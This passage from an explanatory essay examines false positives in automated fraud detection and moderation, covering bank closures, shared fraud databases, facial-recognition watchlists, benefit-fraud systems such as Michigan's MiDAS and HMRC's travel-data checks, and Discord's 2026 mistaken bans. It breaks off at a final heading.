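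Even if this argument is right, a bank can question a customer before making its decision, because it can ask where a deposit came from without disclosing a report. Trew says that banks typically ask the customer about unusual activity first, and advises people with unusual finances to explain them in advance. It is unknown how many closures follow a real exchange of this kind, and the customers in the investigations by the New York Times and AlgorithmWatch often described none.

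In the United Kingdom, customers with most kinds of account opened since 28 April 2026 are now entitled to 90 days' notice of closure and a specific reason, according to *Account frozen or closed*, a guide from Banxta, a company that helps businesses find accounts. The rule does not apply when the provider suspects serious crime or cannot complete its checks, which are the grounds for closures that result from transaction monitoring. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes financial fraud detection from the high-risk category that covers credit scoring.

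Even a customer who explains a suspicious payment may lose the account. *Bank entitled to close account over fraud concerns* (2026), published by New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes the case of a man it calls James, who sold an identification card for $50 in December 2025. The buyer complained to James's bank and asked for a refund. The bank treated the payment as suspected fraud and froze the account. In mid-January it told James what it suspected and that it would close the account, and he promptly sent screenshots of his emails with the buyer. The bank closed the account in late February, saying the law required it to hold information about him that it had been unable to get or confirm.

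James said that the item was lawful and custom-made, and that the buyer had changed his mind. He also said that the freeze disrupted his benefit payments and made it hard to bank elsewhere. He asked for $10,000 in compensation. The ombudsman rejected the complaint, finding that the bank had decided fairly, explained its reasons and allowed reasonable time. The published summary contains no finding that James committed fraud. The ombudsman reviewed the bank's conduct, so an innocent customer could still lose. The summary mentions no automated alert, and the case seems to have begun with the buyer's complaint, which can set off the same chain of events as an alert from a fraud model.

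### Money mules and the closures that stand

A *money mule* is somebody whose bank account criminals use to move stolen money. Some mules are paid accomplices. Others think they are working for a genuine employer, or do not understand why money is passing through their account. Banks have good reason to concentrate on mules. As He and Loh point out, fraudsters can multiply fake accounts and automated scripts cheaply, but they need a real person and an identity check for each additional bank account through which they take money out. Closing those accounts therefore removes the part of an organised fraud that is hardest to replace. A UK government policy paper on mules cites a National Crime Agency estimate that they help launder over £10 billion a year in the country.

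British financial firms closed 238,396 accounts in 2025 on suspicion of money muling, according to Chernenko's *238 тысяч подозрительных счетов в год* (2026), published on a Ukrainian news site. The previous year, firms had identified more than 225,000 people as mules, an increase of 23 per cent, according to *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*, by the trade journalist Rolfe. Growth appears to have slowed, although counts of accounts and people are not strictly comparable. Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026) observed that organised groups were still moving dirty money.

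A wider measure, the number of customer relationships that banks ended mainly because of financial crime, has grown much more. Banks report this number to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator. It rose tenfold, from 45,091 in 2016/17 to 453,230 in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) and the earlier figures quoted in it. The number includes customers whom banks suspected of crimes such as benefit fraud. The increase might reflect more crime, better detection, lower thresholds or changes in reporting, which the FCA's figures do not separate.

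Nobody seems to publish the number of closures that British banks reverse, so the nearest substitute is complaints. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer group Which?, found that the Financial Ombudsman Service received at least 1,389 new complaints about closed current accounts in 2022/23 and upheld 25 per cent of such complaints, or around 350. In the same year, banks ended 317,290 customer relationships because of financial crime, so there was roughly one successful complaint for every 900 closures. This comparison is only approximate because the two counts cover somewhat different closures.

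Neither percentage measures how often banks close accounts unfairly. A quarter of all 317,290 closures would be about 79,000, but the true share is probably lower because people with a good case are more likely to complain. One in 900, or about 350 closures, is probably too low because many innocent customers never reach the ombudsman. The range from 350 to 79,000 is too wide to guide policy. Regulators could narrow it by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of closures, with access to the evidence that banks keep from customers.

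According to Lipson, a customer whose complaint succeeds typically receives an apology and compensation but does not get the account back. The number of reopened accounts would therefore be a poor measure of how many closures were wrong, even if banks published it.

### How one firm's flag reaches others

A bank that closes an account can warn other firms about the customer. In the United Kingdom, banks usually do this through Cifas, a membership body whose National Fraud Database serves more than 750 companies and public bodies, including banks, lenders, insurers and phone companies. A member that believes somebody has committed fraud can file a marker against that person. Other members see the marker when the person applies for an account, a mortgage or a phone contract, and each decides what to do. A marker for misuse of an account stays on the database for up to six years.

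Lipson found that a Cifas member does not have to tell a person when it files a marker against them. The marker does not appear on the person's credit report either. People often discover it only after several firms have refused them, and those failed applications can lower their credit score. To see the marker, they have to make a formal request to Cifas with two forms of identification.

The standard for filing a marker is meant to be higher than the standard for closing an account. For a money mule, it includes evidence that the person knew what they were doing, according to Professional Security's *FCA on money mules*. In one case Lipson cites, the ombudsman accepted that a bank could close a customer's account but ordered it to remove her marker, because the bank had not shown that she was complicit. Another bank had not considered whether its customer was the victim of an attempted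 fraud, and paid him £100.

Firms apply the standard very unevenly. *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), the FCA's review of controls against money mules, covered 25 firms. They had closed nearly 200,000 suspected mule accounts between January 2022 and September 2023, but reported only 37 per cent of the mules to the database. The share ranged from 6 per cent at one firm to 66 per cent at another, according to *FCA finds that firms are falling short in their efforts*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes. A customer of one bank could therefore get a marker for up to six years for conduct that would leave a customer of another bank with a clean record.

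The FCA mainly regarded this as under-reporting, since a mule dropped by one bank can open an account at another. It disagreed with nearly a third of the decisions not to file that it examined. But it also found that firms' investigations of alerts varied in quality. More filing would catch more mules, but it would also spread more mistakes unless firms investigated better.

In Lipson's article, Cifas said that it prevented £1.6 billion of fraud in 2022 and that successful complaints were extremely few compared with the 409,000 cases its members recorded that year. The ombudsman upheld 31 per cent of at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas, or about 360. That is a tiny fraction of the cases, as Cifas says, but it would be small even if errors were common, because people cannot challenge a marker they do not know about. Tim Thomas, a director of a law firm that represents 40 to 60 clients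 a year in disputes over closures and markers, described one marker that took two years to remove. He also said he frequently saw Nigerian clients of good standing wrongly suspected because sterling was hard to obtain in Nigeria and their business money reached them through networks of acquaintances.

Shared fraud databases are receiving more reports. *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Cifas recorded its highest ever number of fraud-risk cases, with many more money mules. National Sira, a second British database, collects fraud intelligence from over 150 organisations. Its users filed 63 per cent more reports in a year about savings accounts receiving fraudulent or disputed funds, according to Finextra's *Savings accounts see huge surge in mule-linked activity*. "Disputed" covers cases like James's, in which a buyer wants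 the money back.

In the United States, banks commonly check new applicants with ChexSystems, an agency that collects records of accounts closed for reasons such as unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, and generally keeps them for five years. Federal credit-reporting law gives applicants more help than Britons have with Cifas. A bank that refuses somebody because of a ChexSystems record must tell them so and name the agency, and the person can get a free copy of the record and dispute mistakes. These rights are less helpful when the record accurately states that a bank closed an account on suspicion of fraud, but the suspicion was wrong.

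### The wrong person with the right name

A shared list can also harm people who were never on it. In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer's credit check from TransUnion, one of the three large American credit bureaus, carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American companies may not do business with. The salesman refused to sell to him, and Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name.

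TransUnion's software compared only first and last names with those on the watchlist, not dates of birth or anything else that could tell two people apart, as the Supreme Court explained in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). Suppose 2,000 Americans share a name with one person on the list. At most one of the matches can be right, and probably none is, since the listed person may live abroad. If the software also required the same date of birth, and the 2,000 birth dates were spread evenly over 55 years, it would wrongly match 0.1 people on average instead of about 2,000.

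Real screening is harder than this because lists may lack an exact date of birth and names have several spellings, so companies often accept near matches. The government can also penalise a company for unknowingly dealing with a listed person, which gives companies reason to be cautious. But TransUnion already had many customers' birth dates in its files, and the false matches cost it almost nothing.

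Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in TransUnion's files during the period in question, and the majority compared each one to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. The comparison only works if nobody intends to send the letter, and TransUnion kept these files in order to sell reports from them. Anyone in the files could have been treated as Ramirez was the next time they applied for credit.

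### The same mechanism with faces

Some shops use cameras to compare customers' faces with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters. As with a fraud database, one shop adds an entry, another gets a match, and a member of staff has to react. However, a shopper cannot avoid the check by declining to give a name.

Sharing makes false matches more likely even if the software stays the same. If q is the chance that an innocent face wrongly matches any single entry, and the list has N entries, then, treating the comparisons as independent,

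chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, or about N × q when q is tiny

If an innocent visitor has a 1 in a million chance of falsely matching each entry on a watchlist, a list of 100 local suspects will produce a false alert for about 1 innocent visitor in 10,000. If shops pool their lists and reach 10,000 entries, the rate rises to about 1 in 100, and a chain with 100,000 innocent visitors a day would get about 1,000 false alerts daily. Operators can reduce false alerts by setting a stricter threshold for a match or limiting each shop's list to nearby suspects, but either step would also make the system miss some thieves.

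The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint alleging that the system produced thousands of false matches, partly because Rite Aid had enrolled blurry pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. According to the complaint, staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, a single entry generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country, which one person could not have caused. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

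Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. It disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of shops that had ended more than three years earlier. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the evidence. Even so, the company could have spotted an error like the 900 alerts in its own logs, without waiting for anyone to complain.

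In the United Kingdom, many retailers use Facewatch, a company that runs a shared watchlist. Two publicised cases involved different errors. In 2024, the BBC reported that staff at a Home Bargains shop had searched a woman's bag and told her to leave after the system matched her to somebody else. Facewatch later admitted the mistake. In 2025, another woman had to leave two Home Bargains shops in Manchester because she had been accused of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls that she had paid for. The software had recognised her correctly, but her watchlist entry was false, so a more accurate camera would not have prevented the error.

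In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London ejected a man who was not on Facewatch's watchlist. Sainsbury's said the software had worked and employees had approached the wrong customer. The man had to send Facewatch his photograph and a copy of his passport before it would confirm that it had no entry for him.

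## Fraud detection in public benefits

Most of the best-documented error rates come from governments, partly because public bodies often have to publish their mistakes, while shops and banks seldom do. When a benefit agency accuses thousands of people of fraud, auditors can inspect its files, courts can question its staff under oath, and legislators can demand figures. The agency can also find out afterwards who was innocent, because payslips or a letter from a school usually show whether somebody was entitled to the money. These error rates are probably higher than average, because they come from systems that attracted an inquiry.

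Official figures can understate how many claims an agency rejects. California's unemployment agency told legislators that it had denied 705,000 claims between the start of the pandemic and June 2021. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), that figure left out 3.4 million claims that the agency rejected on procedural grounds, mostly because it had not received or processed identity documents in time.

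### Michigan's automatic accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS could find people in Michigan guilty of unemployment fraud without any employee looking at the case. A federal judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out:

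1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post.
3. If no answer came, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was honest.
4. It demanded the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
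5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the state could take tax refunds and part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which the software could not assess. Some of the discrepancies were also false. When neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable weekly figures, the agency's policy was to spread earnings evenly over a longer period. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven. Her pay averages $500 a week over the quarter, so she appears to have worked during the weeks she claimed benefits.

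Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency often posted it to an online account they had stopped using. Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits until June 2013. The agency posted her questionnaire in May 2014, and a year later it found that she had committed fraud by not answering. It demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The state sent its letters to Kristen Mendyk's old address, then took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

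Claimants who did open their post could still be confused. Two different notices had the same title and form number, and neither gave the agency's reasons for thinking the claimant had acted on purpose. A new version of the questionnaire also left out the earlier warning that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud.

The first published error rate was 93 per cent. It came from a review of 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported. The state then reviewed every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

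| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

About 15 per cent of the findings made by the computer alone were therefore correct, compared with 56 per cent of those where an investigator took part. Even with an investigator, about 44 per cent of findings were wrong. The gap doesn't prove that investigators corrected the computer's errors, because the cases sent to them may have been stronger to begin with.

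In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was thus much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud, and the agency's rules treated the two as the same. Officials wrote those rules, and a contractor turned them into code. Another contractor, CSG, had advised that an examiner review each recommended decision, but had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to accuse people of fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded".

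The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after employees warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor told the director that an automated system may not make such findings. According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer.

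Redress took much longer. The state refunded more than $20.8 million after its review, but a lawsuit filed in 2015 ended only in January 2024, with a $20 million settlement. The agency first estimated that at least 40,000 people were affected. After a 2019 ruling narrowed the group, 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). In the separate federal case, an appeals court granted two supervisors immunity in 2023. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice before losing any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such notice was inadequate (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

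The agency still had problems with fraud after it reduced automation. During the pandemic, it paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters, according to Bridge Michigan's report on the settlement.

### California's frozen claims

California faced the same wave of identity theft. Its officials estimated that pandemic unemployment fraud might have reached $20 billion, 94 per cent of it in temporary federal programmes that lacked basic safeguards. In December 2020, the state's unemployment agency hired Thomson Reuters, whose Pondera software scores claims for signs of fraud, to check nearly 10 million claims. In a reply published by the California State Auditor, the agency described the check only as a comparison of its data with industry-standard fraud measures, so outsiders can't tell which signals counted against which claimants.

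The contractor flagged 1.1 million claims, and the agency stopped payment on all of them without warning. Claimants had to prove their identity through a new online service or lose the claim. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that about 409,000 had done so by February 2021, while about 454,000 had never opened the email that told them how. Eventually, 600,000 claims, or 55 per cent of those flagged, were confirmed as legitimate. Those claimants went without payments for several weeks.

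At most 45 per cent of the claims the contractor flagged were therefore fraudulent. The true share was probably lower, because a missing reply doesn't prove fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that many claimants who didn't reply had already used up their benefits and had no reason to respond, while others may have tried to send documents and given up. The state nevertheless counted unanswered identity checks as fraud in its own programme, which contributed to an estimate of $1.3 billion in fraud. An alternative estimate was as low as $100 million.

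The analysts recommended giving people 30 days to prove their identity before stopping their benefits. At the state's average benefit of $330 a week, paying the other 500,000 claims for 30 more days would have cost roughly $700 million if all of them were fraudulent and still drawing benefits. The state instead stopped payment first, for perhaps three weeks, which held back about $600 million from people who were entitled to it. Most of that money was only delayed, whereas money paid to a thief usually can't be recovered. But an unemployed worker may need this week's payment for rent, and the state could have stopped payment first only on the claims with the strongest evidence of fraud.

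Fraud scores also caused only part of the harm. The agency issued the 3.4 million procedural rejections while each of its field offices held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail and fewer than 1 per cent of callers reached an employee. About 200,000 of the people rejected on procedural grounds appealed, and 78 per cent of them won.

### Child benefit and the missing return flight

People who move away from the United Kingdom usually lose their right to Child Benefit, but many do not tell HMRC, the tax authority that pays it. In 2024, HMRC began comparing its list of claimants with the Home Office's travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how the method worked and how it failed. If the records suggested that a parent had been abroad for at least 12 weeks, HMRC could stop the payments and ask for proof of residence.

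Most of the records came from details that airlines collect before departure, so they included people who had booked a flight and never boarded. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported that one mother appeared to have left the country while she was in hospital with sepsis. The records covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

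HMRC knew about several of these gaps. In its pilot, experienced staff first looked for recent wages in the payroll tax system and dropped 527 of 4,183 matches. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, those staff were not available, and their temporary replacements lacked the experience to judge payroll records. HMRC therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after it had stopped payments.

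| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Families whose payments stopped | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Share of those families later found eligible or cleared by payroll records | 39% | 59% |
| Share of those families found ineligible | 61% | 38% |

The remaining 3 per cent of the rollout cases were still open in April 2026. Neither column gives an exact error rate. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. It also later let parents confirm their residence by telephone without documents, which probably allowed some ineligible claims through.

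The pilot had already stopped money for 1,411 eligible families. HMRC considered it a success because 61 per cent of its enquiries found ineligible claims, compared with 50 per cent in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks, and took the result as support for stopping payments immediately. HMRC predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible parents, but many parents who had travelled to European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office made matters worse by searching five years of travel instead of 12 months, a mistake HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. Another mistake was that some of the children concerned had not been born when their parents were supposedly abroad.

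HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an algorithm, made each decision to suspend or end a claim. But the staff were following a procedure that treated a match as enough reason to suspend, so their involvement gave parents little protection.

Within two to four weeks of complaints reaching the press and Parliament, HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check, which cleared 5,327 families, and stopped opening new cases. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, compared with estimated savings of £60 million from the rollout. The scheme restarted in March 2026 at 50 cases a week, with ferry and rail data added. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC stops any payments.

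### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The tax authority's model was only one of several causes of what people often call an algorithm scandal.

From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection regulator ruled in 2020 that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed an application could not see why it had scored highly.

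The law and the officials who applied it largely decided what happened next. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of that part, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, suppose a family received €10,000 towards costs of €11,000 and could prove only €10,800 of payments. The authority would reclaim the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed about €180. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable repayment plan.

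Some of the worst cases started without a risk score. A special fraud team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of wrongdoing. It stopped the benefits of hundreds of families who used one of these agencies, without first establishing whether the individual parents had done anything wrong. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) criticised ministers, the tax authority, legislators and the administrative courts.

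No reliable false positive rate exists for the Dutch model. The number of parents who received compensation cannot be used to estimate one because it includes families whom officials pursued by means other than the model.

### Separating the software from the rules

One way to separate the effects of automation from the effects of the rules is to imagine clerks applying the same rules by hand. Michigan's staff sometimes did this, and a clerk who had to treat an unanswered form as intentional fraud would have reached the same wrong result as the computer. State law set the fourfold penalty. In the Dutch case, a parent chosen at random would have faced the same demand to repay a full year's benefit as one chosen by the model.

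Software also supplied false facts, such as flights that nobody took, and removed limits on the number of findings. In Mendyk's case, the computer moved files from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An office of clerks would have needed far longer to make 40,195 findings, and more people might have noticed that something was wrong.

In Michigan, California and the United Kingdom, the agencies also put the burden of proof on claimants and counted a failure to reply against them. This made false positives more harmful and harder to detect, since a person who never received the letter looked the same in the records as one who had no defence. Agencies can reduce this harm without changing the model if they question claimants before stopping payments. An innocent person who sees the letter then has to fill in a form but keeps the income.

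### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to improve the model itself. Its Smart Check system was meant to choose which applications for social assistance to examine more closely, a use that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025), who had unusual access to the project, describe it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

The city avoided many of the faults of the earlier systems. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. A high score led to an investigation by a caseworker and did not stop any payments. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

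Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In tests, it wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, even though nationality was not an input. Other facts about a person can indicate nationality, and the training data reflected earlier decisions about whom to investigate. The team then reweighted the data, giving some past cases more influence on the model and others less, which reduced the difference in tests.

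Whether a model is fair also depends on the measure of fairness used. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 100 faulty applications in the first group and 50 in the second. A model catches 60 per cent of the faulty applications in both groups and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60 | 90 | 40% |
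| Second group | 30 | 95 | 24% |

The model passes one test of fairness because innocent people in both groups face the same risk of an investigation, but it fails another because a flag is much less likely to be right in the second group. When the groups have different rates of fraud, an imperfect model generally cannot pass both tests, so somebody has to choose between them.

Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023. The model was still biased, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also picked cases no better than caseworkers did, so the city could not justify it as a way to investigate fewer innocent people. Amsterdam ended the project that November and let caseworkers decide whom to investigate. Their decisions may not be fairer, since the model had probably learned some of its original bias from investigations that people had chosen.

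## Content moderation and account bans

In Amsterdam, a high score led only to an investigation, during which the applicant kept the money. On a social network, a software match can close an account before any employee reviews the match, and some matches also lead to a report to the authorities.

### How software recognises forbidden material

The simplest method is exact matching. Software turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and looks for the same string in a list made from known illegal files. Identical files always match, but changing a single pixel changes the hash, so anyone can evade the check by resizing the picture.

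*Similarity matching* tolerates such changes. It compares an image's compact digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images and accepts near matches. The standard tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed and donated to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. According to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), PhotoDNA converts an image to greyscale, divides it into blocks and gives each block a number, and these numbers form the fingerprint. Software measures the distance between two fingerprints, and each company decides how small the distance must be for a match.

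Both kinds of matching find only material that somebody has already identified. To find new material, companies train classifiers on labelled examples to estimate how likely an unfamiliar image is to be illegal. Thorn, an organisation that builds such tools, says these classifiers also help sort the material so that investigators can more quickly reach children who are currently being abused.

Discord combines the two approaches. In 2023, its engineers adapted an open-source model that analyses what a picture shows, according to Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). If an image is similar enough to known illegal ones, Discord treats it as possible new abuse material. This can catch images that aren't in any database, but resembling a known image is weaker evidence than being a copy of one.

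In the newest method, an operator gives a large language model a post and the text of a rule and asks whether the post breaks it. The operator can change the rule by rewriting the instructions instead of collecting thousands of new examples. The model can also use context, for instance when somebody quotes a threat in order to condemn it. However, a badly worded instruction can cause the same mistake in every post it covers. Meta began testing enforcement tools of this kind shortly before March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

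### Why a chessboard can match a photograph

A fingerprint leaves out most of the picture, so it changes little when the picture is resized or compressed, but two unrelated pictures can also have similar fingerprints. Suppose a much simplified system divides each picture into nine blocks and records the average brightness of each block, from 0 for black to 10 for white. The distance between two pictures is the sum of the differences in brightness between corresponding blocks.

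| Picture | Brightness of the nine blocks | Distance from the known image |
|---|---|---|
| Known illegal image | 5 6 5 4 5 5 5 4 6 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 5 6 5 4 5 6 5 4 6 | 1 |
| Copy with a dark caption | 5 6 5 4 5 5 3 3 5 | 4 |
| Chessboard | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 4 |
| Beach photograph | 9 9 8 7 6 7 3 2 3 | 23 |

Each block of the chessboard contains about as much black as white, so it averages to a medium grey. A dim photograph with little contrast has almost the same numbers. The chessboard and the copy with a caption have equal distances, so no threshold can separate them. If the operator accepts distances up to 2, the system misses the copy, and raising the limit to 4 catches it but also flags the chessboard.

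Real tools record far more detail, which makes accidental matches much rarer, but these tools also make far more comparisons. NCMEC's database held more than 6.3 million hashes in 2023. If a harmless image had only a 1 in a trillion chance of matching any given hash, a service that checked 10 million harmless images a day would still get about 63 false matches daily. A longer watchlist of faces produces more false alerts for the same reason.

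An automated system can also correctly identify an illegal image but penalize the wrong people. In 2024, 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* reported that members of hacking and fraud groups were trying to get rivals' Discord servers shut down by uploading illegal images to them. More accurate image recognition would not have protected the servers' other members.

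### Strikes and immediate bans

Most platforms do not close an account over one rude post. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation, describes Meta's system in detail. When Meta removes a post, it may also record a *strike* against the account. A first strike usually brings only a warning. Further strikes bring longer restrictions, and Meta disables accounts that reach a set number of standard strikes or a separate number of severe ones. Strikes expire after a year. Meta usually does not record strikes for old posts. The age limit is 90 days for most violations and four years for severe ones.

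Penalties between a warning and a permanent ban depend on the platform. Facebook can suspend an account for increasingly long periods. Instagram responds to rule violations by stopping the account from broadcasting live, rather than suspending it temporarily. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so this penalty doesn't affect smaller accounts, whose owners may go from warnings to a permanent ban. Users would also struggle to work out how close they are to a penalty, because one of Meta's pages sets the threshold for a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another sets it at ten.

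Meta can ban an account without first issuing strikes when it considers a single violation grave enough, such as child sexual exploitation, a credible threat of violence, or some crimes involving high-risk drugs or human exploitation. Waiting for a second offence could allow someone else to be harmed. But an immediate ban removes the protection that multiple strikes give innocent users against occasional moderation mistakes.

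Suppose a network closes accounts after ten strikes in a year and wrongly gives a strike for 1 in 1,000 harmless posts. Someone who publishes 500 harmless posts a year would get one wrong strike every two years on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting ten in one year would be less than one in a billion. Suppose also that the network's detector for child abuse material wrongly flags only 1 in a million harmless posts, but one flag is enough for a ban. The same person would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the account each year. Among 100 million such users, the detector would wrongly close 50,000 accounts a year and the strike system practically none, even though the detector's error rate per post is a thousand times lower.

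A strike system protects some people less than this calculation suggests. A news page with 10,000 posts a year would receive ten wrong strikes on average. Errors also cluster, because someone who often writes about a subject the software misjudges will be flagged repeatedly.

Slow enforcement also harms people. The Oversight Board's case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted the account ten times for other violations, but each time it only blocked live broadcasts. Meta reviewed the threats and banned the account after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and the Board upheld the ban. Someone without such contacts might have waited longer.

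### The Discord bans of 2026

When a single match can lead to a ban, the main protection against a false match is an employee who looks at the image before the ban. Discord wrote in 2023 that its staff reviewed anything other than an exact PhotoDNA match. But between May and early July 2026, it banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless images.

The problem became widely known when users complained that Discord had banned them for pictures of grids, such as chessboards and inventory screens from the video game Minecraft. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) reports that one user said a Minecraft screenshot had led to a permanent suspension for alleged child abuse material. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) also lists spreadsheets among the flagged images.

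Discord explained itself in a series of posts on X, which a forum user copied in full (donn, in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*). Together with the 2023 article, they show how the process was meant to work:

1. Software compares an uploaded image with known harmful material.
2. If it finds a match, Discord temporarily stops the account from uploading.
3. An employee reviews the image.
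4. If the image is harmless, the account returns to normal. If it is illegal, Discord removes it, bans the user permanently and reports them to NCMEC.

A bug turned the pause in step 2 into a ban. Employees then reviewed the images and cleared the accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place. Discord counted around 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before its statement, and 200 more over the following weekend.

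Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, gave slightly lower figures. He wrote that only about 200 of the bans were over grid-like images and roughly 8,000 were over "other benign images", according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. Chessboards therefore explain only a small part of the problem. Discord did not identify in its statement the tool that made the false matches or the images they matched, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault lay in a fingerprint like the one in the example or in the newer model that compares what pictures show.

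The reviewers made the right decision about these accounts, but it had no effect. Discord's statement that an employee "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken" described the intended process, and even that process paused uploads before the review. To find the fault, an auditor would have had to check what happened to the accounts after the review, because both the written procedure and the reviewers' work would have shown a human check with no apparent problem.

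Discord could have found the mistaken bans without any complaints because, unlike a shop that has blocked a payment, it already had its own employees' verdicts on file. A daily count of accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned would have been enough. That count should have been close to zero, but it would have risen into the thousands. Discord conceded that it "should have caught this sooner".

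Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected. Users disputed this in a note attached to its post, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. The article adds that the bans were few compared with Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. They affected about 1 user in 24,000. That figure does not show how reliable the matching is, because Discord did not publish how many accounts the system flagged correctly in the same weeks.

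### Meta's bans from 2025 on

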